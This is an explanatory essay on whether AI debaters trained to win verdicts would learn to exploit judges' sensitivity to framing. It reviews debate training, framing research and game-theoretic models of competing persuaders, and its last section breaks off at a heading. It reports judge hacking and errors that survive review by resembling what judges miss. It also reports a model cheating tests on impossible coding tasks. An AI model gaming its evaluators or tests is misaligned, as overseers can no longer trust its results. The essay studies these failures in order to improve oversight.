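# Whether AI debaters trained to win would learn to exploit judges' sensitivity to framing

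## How debate training works and what a framing effect is

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers a human supervisor cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker language model. The judge picks a winner, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as an approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system more capable than its overseer. They hoped that a judge who could never find the flaw in a long argument might still recognise it once a rival debater pointed it out.

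Verdicts depend on more than facts and reasons, though. People sometimes reverse a choice when someone describes the same options in different words, which psychologists call a framing effect. A debater rewarded for winning verdicts could therefore earn more reward through either better arguments or more persuasive wording. Whether training would teach it to rely on wording depends partly on how the debate game works and partly on how judges reach their verdicts.

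### The game and its reward

In the basic version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour the debater who said "the most useful true thing". Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind with another statement, so the judge compares the two destinations without reading every argument about either. The debate takes place during training, and the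 finished system can just give its opening answer.

Taking turns may favour whoever speaks first or last, so some designs use simultaneous speeches. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge, a language model, read all four speeches, named a winner and gave its confidence, between 50% and 100%.

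Training turns the judge's verdict into a reward for each debater. If one receives r, the other receives 1 − r, so one can gain only at the other's expense. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked their judge model for eight independent verdicts on each debate and set r to the share that favoured the first debater, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75 to one side and 0.25 to the other. Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence as r. In both designs, the reward depends only on the verdict, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excess length, and has no term for whether the winning speech was accurate, fair or complete.

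Usually a single model plays both sides, which is called self-play. The model writes several speeches for the same position, and the judge gives each one a reward. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write speeches like the more successful ones and less likely to write speeches like the others. The updated model debates itself again, so each side faces a harder opponent as the other improves, which is how programs reached superhuman strength at Go.

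Arnesen and colleagues' version shows exactly what such an update responds to. They took pairs of speeches, y₀ and y₁, that defended the same side of the same question, and trained the model to prefer y₀ with probability

σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁)),

where r is the confidence in that side that the judge is expected to end with after the speech, γ is a constant that sets how much differences in reward count, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the judge's confidence ends at 0.60 after one speech and 0.55 after the other. The formula pushes the model towards the more successful speech by the same amount whether the extra 0.05 came from a new fact or from a better-chosen word.

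The judge normally stays fixed while the debaters train. Kenton and colleagues froze theirs, and Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on human verdicts beforehand. Irving and colleagues also kept the judge fixed in their first experiment, reasoning that training it alongside the debaters would require knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. The opponent adapts from one round to the next but the judge does not, so either debater can keep exploiting any consistent quirk it finds in the judge's verdicts.

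### Who chooses the side

Researchers use "debate" for several arrangements, and the differences matter for framing. In one arrangement, the experimenter assigns each debater a side. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters argued about short stories that the judge could not read, with one defending the correct answer to a comprehension question and the other defending the most tempting wrong answer. A debater assigned the wrong answer soon runs out of good evidence and then must rely mostly on how it selects and presents material.

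Irving and colleagues instead envisioned debaters who choose what to argue and may even agree, so that nobody is forced to lie. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried an intermediate form called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given unprompted and its opponent argues for the other.

In the proposer-and-critic form, the debate is about a single answer. A proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, the proposer sometimes replies, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution. Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors used this form with mathematics problems in their 2026 experiment. The critic received a reward of 1 − r whether or not the solution was right, so it gained from every rejection.

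Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate, which Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single AI or human expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, without an opponent. In many versions, the judge may ask questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues ran consultancy for as many rounds as debate, which makes the two easier to compare. The gap between their results roughly measures how much an opponent helps. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have a strong incentive to point out.

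### What a framing effect is

The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

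| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

The rows describe the same two programmes, each with an expected toll of 400 deaths out of 600. Yet support for the certain outcome fell by fifty percentage points when the wording changed from survival to death. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

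Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. If v is subjective value and we ignore how people distort probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth more than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, since v(200) > ⅓·v(600). For the same reason, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600. The wording sets the reference point, and so determines whether a person compares the options as gains or as losses.

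Each respondent read only one wording, which limits what the design can show about debate. A judge in a debate hears from two sides, and the second could restate the 200 saved as 400 dead.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. Equivalency framing describes the same facts in logically equivalent words, as in the disease problem, or when an economic programme promises 95% employment instead of 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing draws attention to some relevant considerations over others. People's opinions of a Ku Klux Klan rally, for instance, can depend on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. These are different considerations and both are relevant, so a judge who responds to the change of emphasis has not obviously made a mistake.

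Anchoring occurs when an early number, hypothesis or comparison pulls later judgment towards it. A debater arguing about a city's budget for homeless shelters might open with a much larger city's figure, which may raise the sum the judge considers reasonable even if the two cities have little in common. The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Druckman describes a survey in which 36% of Americans would let reporters from Communist countries work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about American reporters in Russia. The earlier question supplied a comparison but also drew attention to fairness, and Druckman considers the effect closer to emphasis framing.

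Selective emphasis leads a judge by true statements, chosen to leave out or play down what tells against the speaker's side. It overlaps with emphasis framing, though a speaker can put liberty at the centre of an issue without hiding anything. Irving and colleagues' first experiment contains an unusually pure case. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. Each claimed a digit and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. The pixels were always real, but the dishonest debater could choose which ones to show. When the image was a 5, it could trace the lower curve so that the digit looked like a 6, and the honest debater could answer with pixels at the upper right, where most sixes have none. On six random pixels the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With the two debaters choosing, and the dishonest one obliged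 to name its false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of games. Refutation worked well here, and still a debater that showed only true evidence misled the judge in about one game in nine. (A search program picked the pixels for both sides, so the result shows what was there to exploit, and leaves open what training would have found.)

### Three claims inside one question

The worry that debaters would learn to exploit framing combines three claims that need separate evidence. A consideration is a fact, consequence or principle that bears on a question, however it is worded. Let r(C, f, g) be the probability that the judge decides for debater A when the debate covers considerations C, A frames them as f, and debater B frames its reply as g.

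The least demanding claim is that framing can change a verdict, meaning that r changes when f changes and C and g stay the same. The size of that change is the judge's framing sensitivity. The disease problem supports this claim for people answering a questionnaire.

Whether training would lead debaters to such frames is a separate question from whether judges are sensitive to them. For that to happen, the model must produce effective frames often enough during self-play for the algorithm to reinforce them, and the resulting increase in wins must be detectable above the ordinary noise in verdicts. A judge's sensitivity to framing would do little harm if better facts always improved a debater's chances of winning more than framing did, and models learned to supply those facts instead.

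The last claim concerns the opponent, whose reply would have to fail to cancel the frame. B chooses g after reading f, and will choose whatever lowers r most. Against a plain wording f₀, the frame f pays only if

min over g of r(C, f, g) > min over g of r(C, f₀, g).

If no frame passes this test, the verdicts would still follow the considerations, however often debaters reframed the issue. Equal skill on the two sides does not guarantee that outcome, because one side may have a more appealing frame available. Framing exploitation means winning more often through presentation or selection that adds no relevant consideration, and it requires all three claims to hold.

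Judge hacking, which means raising one's reward by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, is harder to detect on value questions because they have no reference answers. On mathematics problems, Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors detected it by comparing verdicts with reference answers and finding that the correlation between the two fell. They could not have done this for a question such as whether a city should permit a rally. The same researchers acknowledge that without an "objective truth anchor" a judge model may find it much harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied disputed claims about COVID-19, but even it scored its judges on factual accuracy.

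Some framing effects can be detected without knowing the right answer. If a judge reverses a verdict when "95% employment" is reworded as "5% unemployment", the wording has decided the verdict at least once. A reversal doesn't show this for emphasis framing, because a change of emphasis brings different considerations forward. Druckman points out that calling the result manipulation would require knowing what the person would have preferred under other circumstances, which are often ill-defined.

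Proponents of debate have known about this gap from the start. OpenAI's 2018 summary of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, listed tests on "value-laden questions where human biases play a role" as future work. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that debate had made a research system safe. They excluded questions involving value judgements from the system's domain and limited it to areas where they expected human judges to have less systematic bias.

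There are three views on what would happen if developers trained debaters on value questions anyway. One is that training to win would select for framing, because debaters would be rewarded for anything that moves the verdict in their favor. Another is that a capable opponent would make framing useless by pointing out each frame and offering a competing one, so honest argument would remain the best strategy when both debaters are skilled. The third is that reframing a value question is often legitimate argument, because people form their preferences on these questions partly while answering them, and a new frame can show them something they had neglected.

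## The case that training to win would select for framing

Training reinforces whatever influences the verdict, so debaters will learn to use framing if it influences the judge. This can happen without any intent to mislead, as long as some speeches in self-play happen to describe the choice in a way that suits the judge and so win slightly more often. Researchers at Google DeepMind have said that judge hacking is probably the default. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) starts from a similar concern, that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's biases, although its human judges became more accurate through debate.

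Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward fitted to people's preferences between responses. Let g be any feature of a response, such as whether it opens with a loss. In an idealised version of this training, the average of g changes by

Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)],

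where r is the reward, β sets how hard training pushes towards reward, and both the covariance and the average E run over the model's responses before training. Since exp(βr) rises with r, a feature becomes more common if it tends to accompany high reward. The formula has no term for the model's intentions. Shapira and his co-authors had sycophancy in mind, which often grows after training on human preferences, but their theorem applies to any measurable feature. It does assume a fixed reward. In a debate the reward also depends on the opponent's reply, so at best the theorem describes one round of training against an opponent that stands still.

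By the same mathematics, a rare frame would spread slowly at first. For a feature that a speech either has or lacks, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of speeches that have it. That product is 0.25 for a frame in half of all speeches and about 0.01 for a frame in one speech out of a hundred. Rare frames can still spread because each round builds on the previous one, although training cannot spread a frame that the model never produces. Suppose, for illustration, that a frame begins in 1% of speeches and that each round multiplies its odds by 1.5. If it kept that advantage for twelve rounds, it would appear in about 57% of speeches.

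### How selection divides its gains

A simple example shows how much of a debater's improvement could come from framing. The numbers are invented for illustration. A debater writes n speeches for the same side, and the judge's response to each one is a score

s = q + f,

where q is the strength of the speech's considerations and f is the pull of its frame. Both vary from speech to speech, independently and with normal distributions. The debater keeps the speech with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n, which serves here as a cheap stand-in for training.

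The best of 16 speeches scores, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Under the rule in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), each part of the score contributes to that gain in proportion to its variance. If q and f both have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The winning speech then beats the average by about 2.50, of which 1.25 comes from better considerations and 1.25 from a more appealing frame.

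If the spread of q falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the variances of q and f are 0.25 and 1, so framing accounts for four fifths of the gain. The winning speech improves by about 1.58 in f and only 0.40 in q.

A judge may care far more about considerations than about wording and still select mainly for wording when the speeches contain nearly the same considerations. The judge gives wording no more weight than when the considerations vary widely, but wording is now the main way the speeches differ.

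In this model, stricter selection never makes q worse on average. In experiments by Gao and his co-authors, however, the true score rose at first and later fell as they optimised harder against an imperfect proxy for it. They concluded that this simple division of gains did not fully explain the result. They also found a similar relation between the optimised score and the true score for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, which gives some support to using one method as a stand-in for the other.

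### Why considerations may vary less on value questions

In a debate about a story that the judge cannot read, a single new quotation can settle the question, so speeches may differ greatly in the strength of their considerations. In a debate about whether the state should ban homeschooling, by contrast, both debaters probably know the main considerations before they start.

*From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence for this. A professional debater wrote at most seven key points for each side of 28 controversial topics, with ten minutes a side to list candidates and without seeing anyone else's arguments. Annotators then compared those points with about 6,500 arguments written by members of the public. They matched 72.5% of the arguments to at least one key point, agreed that only 4.7% matched none, and were divided about the rest. The sixth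 and seventh points added little coverage.

The matches also show that one consideration can be worded in many ways. A member of the public wrote that forcing people to retire at a certain age creates an "experience drain", and the debater's key point was that mandatory retirement reduces institutional knowledge. A model can produce any number of more versions by changing the comparison, the order or the person whose loss comes first. Rewording a point doesn't add a new consideration, and neither does choosing which of seven familiar points to lead with and which to leave out.

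This evidence is limited because the arguments were short and the study measured what the public tends to say about a topic. A capable debater might find considerations that neither the public nor a professional would think of in ten minutes. The key points are also broad headings, and much of a consideration's strength can depend on details they leave out, such as how much knowledge a firm loses and how soon it recovers. If debaters differ mainly in their command of such details, the spread of q could remain large on value questions too.

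The spread of f is just as uncertain. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to describe gains or losses. For a typical choice, the average difference in persuasiveness was small, a correlation of about 0.10. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, however, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted human verdicts on debates between AI systems by 8.6 percentage points through presentation alone. Neither result gives the ratio that matters here, the variation in framing relative to that in considerations among one model's own speeches. Nobody appears to have measured this ratio for value questions.

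### Which assumptions carry the result

The equal treatment of q and f in the score does little work in the example. Independence and the normal distributions do more.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied what happens when a goal and the error in measuring it are correlated. If a is the variance of q, b the variance of f and c their covariance, then q receives

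(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

of the gain in score. Their own result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, but this division holds for any two jointly normal quantities. Applied to the best of 16 speeches, it gives the following gains.

| Spread of q | Spread of f | Correlation | Gain in q | Gain in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
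| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 1.58 |

A positive correlation between the strength of a speech's considerations and the appeal of its framing is plausible if strong considerations are easier to present attractively. Selecting for appealing speeches would then also select for better considerations, which weakens the case that training to win selects for framing. A negative correlation is plausible when speeches have a length limit, since a sentence of vivid description leaves less room for reasons. At a correlation of −0.5, selection doesn't improve the considerations, and below −0.5 it makes them worse even as the judge's scores rise.

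The shape of the distributions also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, whose extreme values are very rare, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common. Harder optimisation still improves true quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but heavy-tailed errors can account for the entire gain in score. In a debate, heavy-tailed errors would mean that a few frames sway judges enormously, so a speech with a very high score would usually contain one of those frames and considerations no better than average.

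Kwa and his co-authors found that the scores from two open reward models, which score responses in place of people, looked mostly light-tailed. That counts somewhat against the extreme version of the worry, although the models were scoring single responses, not debates. The researchers also concede that their independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. A judge's confidence cannot exceed 100%, and a cap on reward prevents the worst outcome in their analysis of RLHF. The cap offers less protection under best-of-n, which depends only on how the speeches rank.

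### Why the surviving frames would be hard to notice

Selection also affects which frames remain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research. Much of that research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Human feedback on such tasks trains an agent to produce work that looks correct to its reviewers. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice, so the errors that remain resemble the ones they miss. This can happen even if the agent is not scheming, which the paper defines as covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Continued training could also make the errors increasingly hard to spot.

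As an invented example, suppose a model's speeches contain 50 crude tricks, of which judges notice 80%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they notice 10%. If training removes every trick that a judge notices, 10 crude and 45 subtle ones remain. There are fewer tricks overall, but the share that judges tend to miss has risen from half to 82%. Similarly, a judge may penalise an obvious scare story but accept a slanted comparison that reads like a neutral summary. Judges' sense that they were treated fairly would then be poor evidence that debaters had stopped framing.

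Value questions seem to fit the paper's description of fuzzy tasks, at least where reasonable people disagree about the answer. Judgement on them is harder to call "flawed" without reference answers, so the argument applies most easily to equivalency framing.

Bowkis and colleagues support their argument with examples, but not with an experiment that tracks how errors change during training. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given impossible coding tasks. A debater who must defend the weaker side is in a somewhat similar position, because honest work may not earn the reward. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, though, that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch.

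Its authors, who include Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, doubt that existing forms of debate solve the problem. Debate is supposed to break a hard question into parts that a person can judge. They expect some of those parts to remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. On a value question, one such part is often the final weighing of, say, liberty against safety. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole.

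They also warn that reviewers share systematic biases, so adding judges may not help. For example, averaging eight verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues do, reduces random variation in the reward but preserves any bias that a frame introduces into all eight. With less noise, debaters would more easily learn which frames consistently work.

### Trial and reward can replace a theory of the judge

A debater may be able to exploit framing without understanding the judge's psychology well enough to predict which frames would work. Such predictions are hard even for people who make them for a living. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which political professionals and members of the public tried to predict the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues. The professionals did no better than the public, and according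 to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, neither group did much better than chance.

However, selection needs several attempts and a measurement of how each one did, not a prediction. Between 2013 and 2015, the publisher Upworthy ran more than 27,000 tests of headlines and images this way. As *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes, each test usually compared four or five combinations for the same article by showing them to randomly chosen viewers. Upworthy could find the most-clicked version without knowing why people clicked. Clicking takes much less thought than reaching a considered verdict, but training debaters to win would follow the same procedure.

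Political advertising is a closer comparison. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Features that academics and consultants consider persuasive, such as tone, messenger and emotional appeal, predicted little about an advertisement's effect, and some that seemed to work in 2018 failed in 2020. Yet the effects did vary, with a standard deviation of roughly half the average effect. In the paper's simulations, campaigns often did best by spending over 10% of their media budget on finding the better advertisements. Some advertisements also contained better facts than others, so framing accounts for only part of the variation.

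O'Keefe and Hoeken's review found that the effect of most message design choices varied so much between studies that the version that was better on average could easily be worse in the next application. A fixed rule such as "always describe losses" would therefore be a poor guide. A language model can learn to adapt its framing to each debate, because it sees the question and the earlier speeches before it chooses its words. Over the course of training, many small rewards might in effect teach it to predict how the judge will respond.

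Noise in the verdicts limits how strongly training can select for framing. By the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need more than 500 verdicts on each of two wordings to detect a shift of 8.6 percentage points from an even split, and nearly 10,000 on each to detect a shift of two points. A training algorithm doesn't have to pass such a test and can combine weak signals from many debates, but noise still slows its learning. Human verdicts are expensive, while a model judge can supply millions. Small framing effects would therefore be easiest to learn from a model judge, and the resulting frames would suit that model's quirks, which people may or may not share.

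## The case that a capable opponent would make framing useless

The argument from selection mostly leaves out the other debater. In self-play, a debater that wins a few debates with a frame soon faces an opponent that has the same abilities and is rewarded for defeating that frame. Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on this pressure. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

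### Why honest play should win

Irving and colleagues hope that, if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, both debaters will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. A debater that opens with a lie gives its opponent something to refute, so it does better to open with a statement that has no good refutation. The same reasoning applies to the opponent's reply.

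Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this could work even if the judge knows very little. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split that half and give a count for each part. After about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. If Alice's counts are all correct, Bob has no error to point to.

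Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They present this as an analogy for debate with people. The judge in the proof is a fixed procedure that checks the last step correctly, so the proof does not cover judges who are sensitive to wording.

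Later theory has strengthened the guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which might depend on that strategy in a complicated way. The difference matters for framing because an opponent could fail to find the perfect answer to a frame even if one exists. However, both guarantees concern incorrect claims, and "400 people die" correctly describes the programme in the disease problem.

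### How an opponent could answer a frame

The argument extends from lies to frames only if the opponent can undo a statement that is true but slanted. It could restate the choice, for example by giving the deaths as well as the lives saved. It could supply a fact that the first speaker left out. It could also point out the framing itself, for instance by telling the judge that a much larger city's budget is a poor starting point for judging this city's. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question.

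The original proposal also had a stricter rule, under which judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* explains that this should stop optimal debaters from lying, but suits human debaters less well because they make honest mistakes, such as misreading the story. The rule would be even harder to apply to framing, because any description of a choice emphasises something and judges would have to vote against every debater.

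Naming a frame may also not remove its effect. Irving and colleagues want a single exposed flaw to be enough to defeat an argument, but they acknowledge that judges may find this unnatural. A judge who hears one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point from the same debater may keep believing the convincing one even after the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

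Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem, belief bias, which is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe. They expect optimal debaters to try to influence this bias. These attempts would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise. The same condition applies to framing. Irving and colleagues also say it is easy to doubt that debate would work for complex moral questions, even if it works for telling cats from dogs.

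Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how much the rules can matter. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games when the dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. It won 74.4% when any wrong answer from the judge counted as a win for the dishonest debater, who could then change its story during the game. With four pixels, the two figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Framing looks more like the version without a commitment. A debater can present homeschooling as a matter of liberty in one speech and of children's welfare in the next without contradicting itself, so its opponent has a harder time holding it to one position.

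### A game of framing and exposing

A hypothetical game shows how effective the reply has to be. Two debaters have equally strong considerations. Each can speak plainly, frame the choice, or speak plainly and expose any frame the other uses. The table gives the first debater's chance of winning, using invented numbers.

| First debater | Opponent speaks plainly | Opponent frames | Opponent exposes frames |
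|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks plainly | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| Frames | 59% | 50% | 44% or 53% |
| Exposes frames | 50% | 56% or 47% | 50% |

Suppose a debater that uses framing wins only 44% of debates in which the opponent exposes the frame. Exposing the frame then wins 56% of the time, which makes it the best reply to framing. Debaters that expose frames become more common as long as any debaters still use framing, and framing eventually disappears.

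Suppose that exposing the frame cuts the framer's advantage from the nine points it has over a plain speaker to three, so the framer still wins 53% of debates. Framing is then the best choice whatever the opponent does. An opponent who exposes the frame wins 47%, while one who also frames wins 50%, so both sides learn to frame.

Framing will die out only if debaters win less than 50% of the time when their frames are exposed. At exactly 50%, a framer loses nothing when the opponent exposes the frame and gains nine points when the opponent misses it. The judge must therefore penalize the debater who used the frame. Setting the frame aside and deciding on the considerations is good judging, but it gives debaters no reason to stop framing.

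Even when framing dies out, it may come back. When there are no frames to expose, debaters that can expose them win no more often than debaters that cannot, so the reward does not maintain that skill. In the 44% version, framing becomes advantageous again once more than 40% of opponents speak plainly and do not expose frames. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar cycle, in which honest debaters forget how to point out flaws and one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, but they warn that this is not guaranteed.

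Looking for frames to expose may also use up words. If that means a debater prepared to expose them wins only 49% of debates against a plain speaker, the 44% version of the game settles with about 6% of debaters framing. The game leaves out speeches that both frame the choice and expose the opponent's frame, which a skilled debater would probably try.

### When both sides frame and the verdict stays the same

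In the 53% version, both debaters frame every time and each wins half the debates, as they would if both spoke plainly. Training has taught them to frame, but the frames cancel out. A developer therefore could not tell whether the verdicts had become less reliable by counting the frames in trained debaters' speeches.

Legal representation may be a real example of this. In *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013) studied disputes including public wage disputes in New Jersey that went to final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's offer. Each side had a strong incentive to hire a lawyer, and over the years nearly all did. Yet agreeing not to hire lawyers would have been cheaper and, it appears, would not have changed the outcomes. Lawyers do much more than frame a case, so the study shows only that the effects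 of competing advocates can cancel out.

Frames are less likely to cancel out if one side's is better. If one debater's frame raises their win rate by nine percentage points, the other's by three, and the effects add, the first wins 56% of otherwise even debates when both use frames.

Even if the debaters' framing cancelled out throughout training, the framing they learned could still matter afterward, because a user might receive the finished system's framed answer without an opponent's reply.

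### What competing persuaders reveal

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between parties who can withhold information but cannot fake it leaves a decision maker well informed. Competition is not generally enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. When the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision maker to be sophisticated or to know the subject, because each side wants to reveal what the other would hide. Debaters' interests are directly opposed, so this result supports the view that an opponent would defeat selective omission.

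The opponent needs enough time to reveal the missing facts, though. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a game in which debaters take turns revealing true features of the world, one at a time. The judge updates correctly on each feature but can take in only a limited number. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, either debater can reveal all of them alone, and optimal debaters give the correct answer. With fewer rounds, the error can be large. If each turn covered one point, a value question with seven key points on each side would need fourteen rounds for this guarantee to apply. Real speeches can cover several points, but length limits still leave room for selective emphasis.

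Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition can either increase or reduce the information that persuaders reveal. The outcome is guaranteed to be at least as informative as the one the persuaders would choose together if, roughly, the information available to each persuader lets them move alone to any more informative outcome. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows that directly opposed persuaders always have an equilibrium in which they all fully reveal the truth, but leaves open whether they would reach it.

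These results fit a debate in which one side omits a fact that the other can supply. But once one debater reveals a fact, the other can still offer an interpretation that makes it count for less. The models leave out this possibility because they assume that the audience knows how to interpret what it learns.

### Competition over what the facts mean

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) present a theory of disputes in which everyone has the same data and persuaders compete by proposing interpretations of it. The audience adopts whichever interpretation makes the data most probable, given what it believed beforehand.

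In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and initially considers every success rate equally likely. In truth, the entrepreneur's success rate never changed, which gives the next company a 57% chance. A persuader says the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter, and the estimate rises to 80%. The five results had a probability of 1.7% under the true account and 8.3% under the persuader's, so the investor accepts the persuader's account even after hearing the true one.

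An opposing persuader stops this manipulation, but also stops the investor from learning from the record. The interpretation that fits best is that the record was bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability, in which case the investor can learn nothing about that ability from it. Any interpretation that moves the investor further from the initial estimate must make the record less probable, so the opponent can offer one that fits better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if one persuader wants a higher estimate, another wants a lower one, and the investor will consider any interpretation, the only equilibrium leaves the investor with the initial estimate of 50%.

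Applied to debate, this would mean that competing frames could cancel out and still harm the verdict. A judge who initially favoured banning a rally would still favour banning it, whatever evidence the debaters had produced. If the judge will consider only some interpretations, competition pushes beliefs only part of the way back to where they started.

Honest debaters would also have a reason to frame. In the same example, a persuader who wants the investor's estimate to be high can push it to 99% against an opponent who insists on the true interpretation. The persuader can reach only 76% if the opponent, still aiming for the correct estimate, may use a false interpretation that fits the record better. Supplying more facts may not help. In the model in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023), full disclosure can backfire when a well-meaning source of data competes with a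 biased interpreter.

Among these models, Schwartzstein and Sunderam's comes closest to a dispute over emphasis framing, but it makes strong assumptions. The audience cannot come up with its own interpretations and does not adjust for a persuader's bias, although Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results hold when these assumptions are relaxed somewhat. A judge weighing liberty against safety also has no record that could decide between the two frames by being more probable under one of them. None of the models covers equivalency framing, since all of their audiences would treat "200 saved" and "400 die" as the same information.

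In an online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the audience into two parts. The information component is what the audience gains by replacing its own interpretation with the true one, and the framing component is the further change when it adopts the persuader's interpretation instead. This division needs a true interpretation as its baseline, and there may not be one when people disagree about how to weigh liberty against safety.

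## The case that reframing on value questions is often legitimate argument

Saying that a debater exploits a judge's sensitivity to framing implies that the judge would have reached a better verdict without the frame. But a value question may have no correct verdict, and a debater that redescribes the choice may be helping the judge work out what matters.

The defence of reframing relies on the claims that people often have no settled preference for a frame to distort, and that a new description can give someone a good reason to choose differently.

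### Preferences that form while people answer

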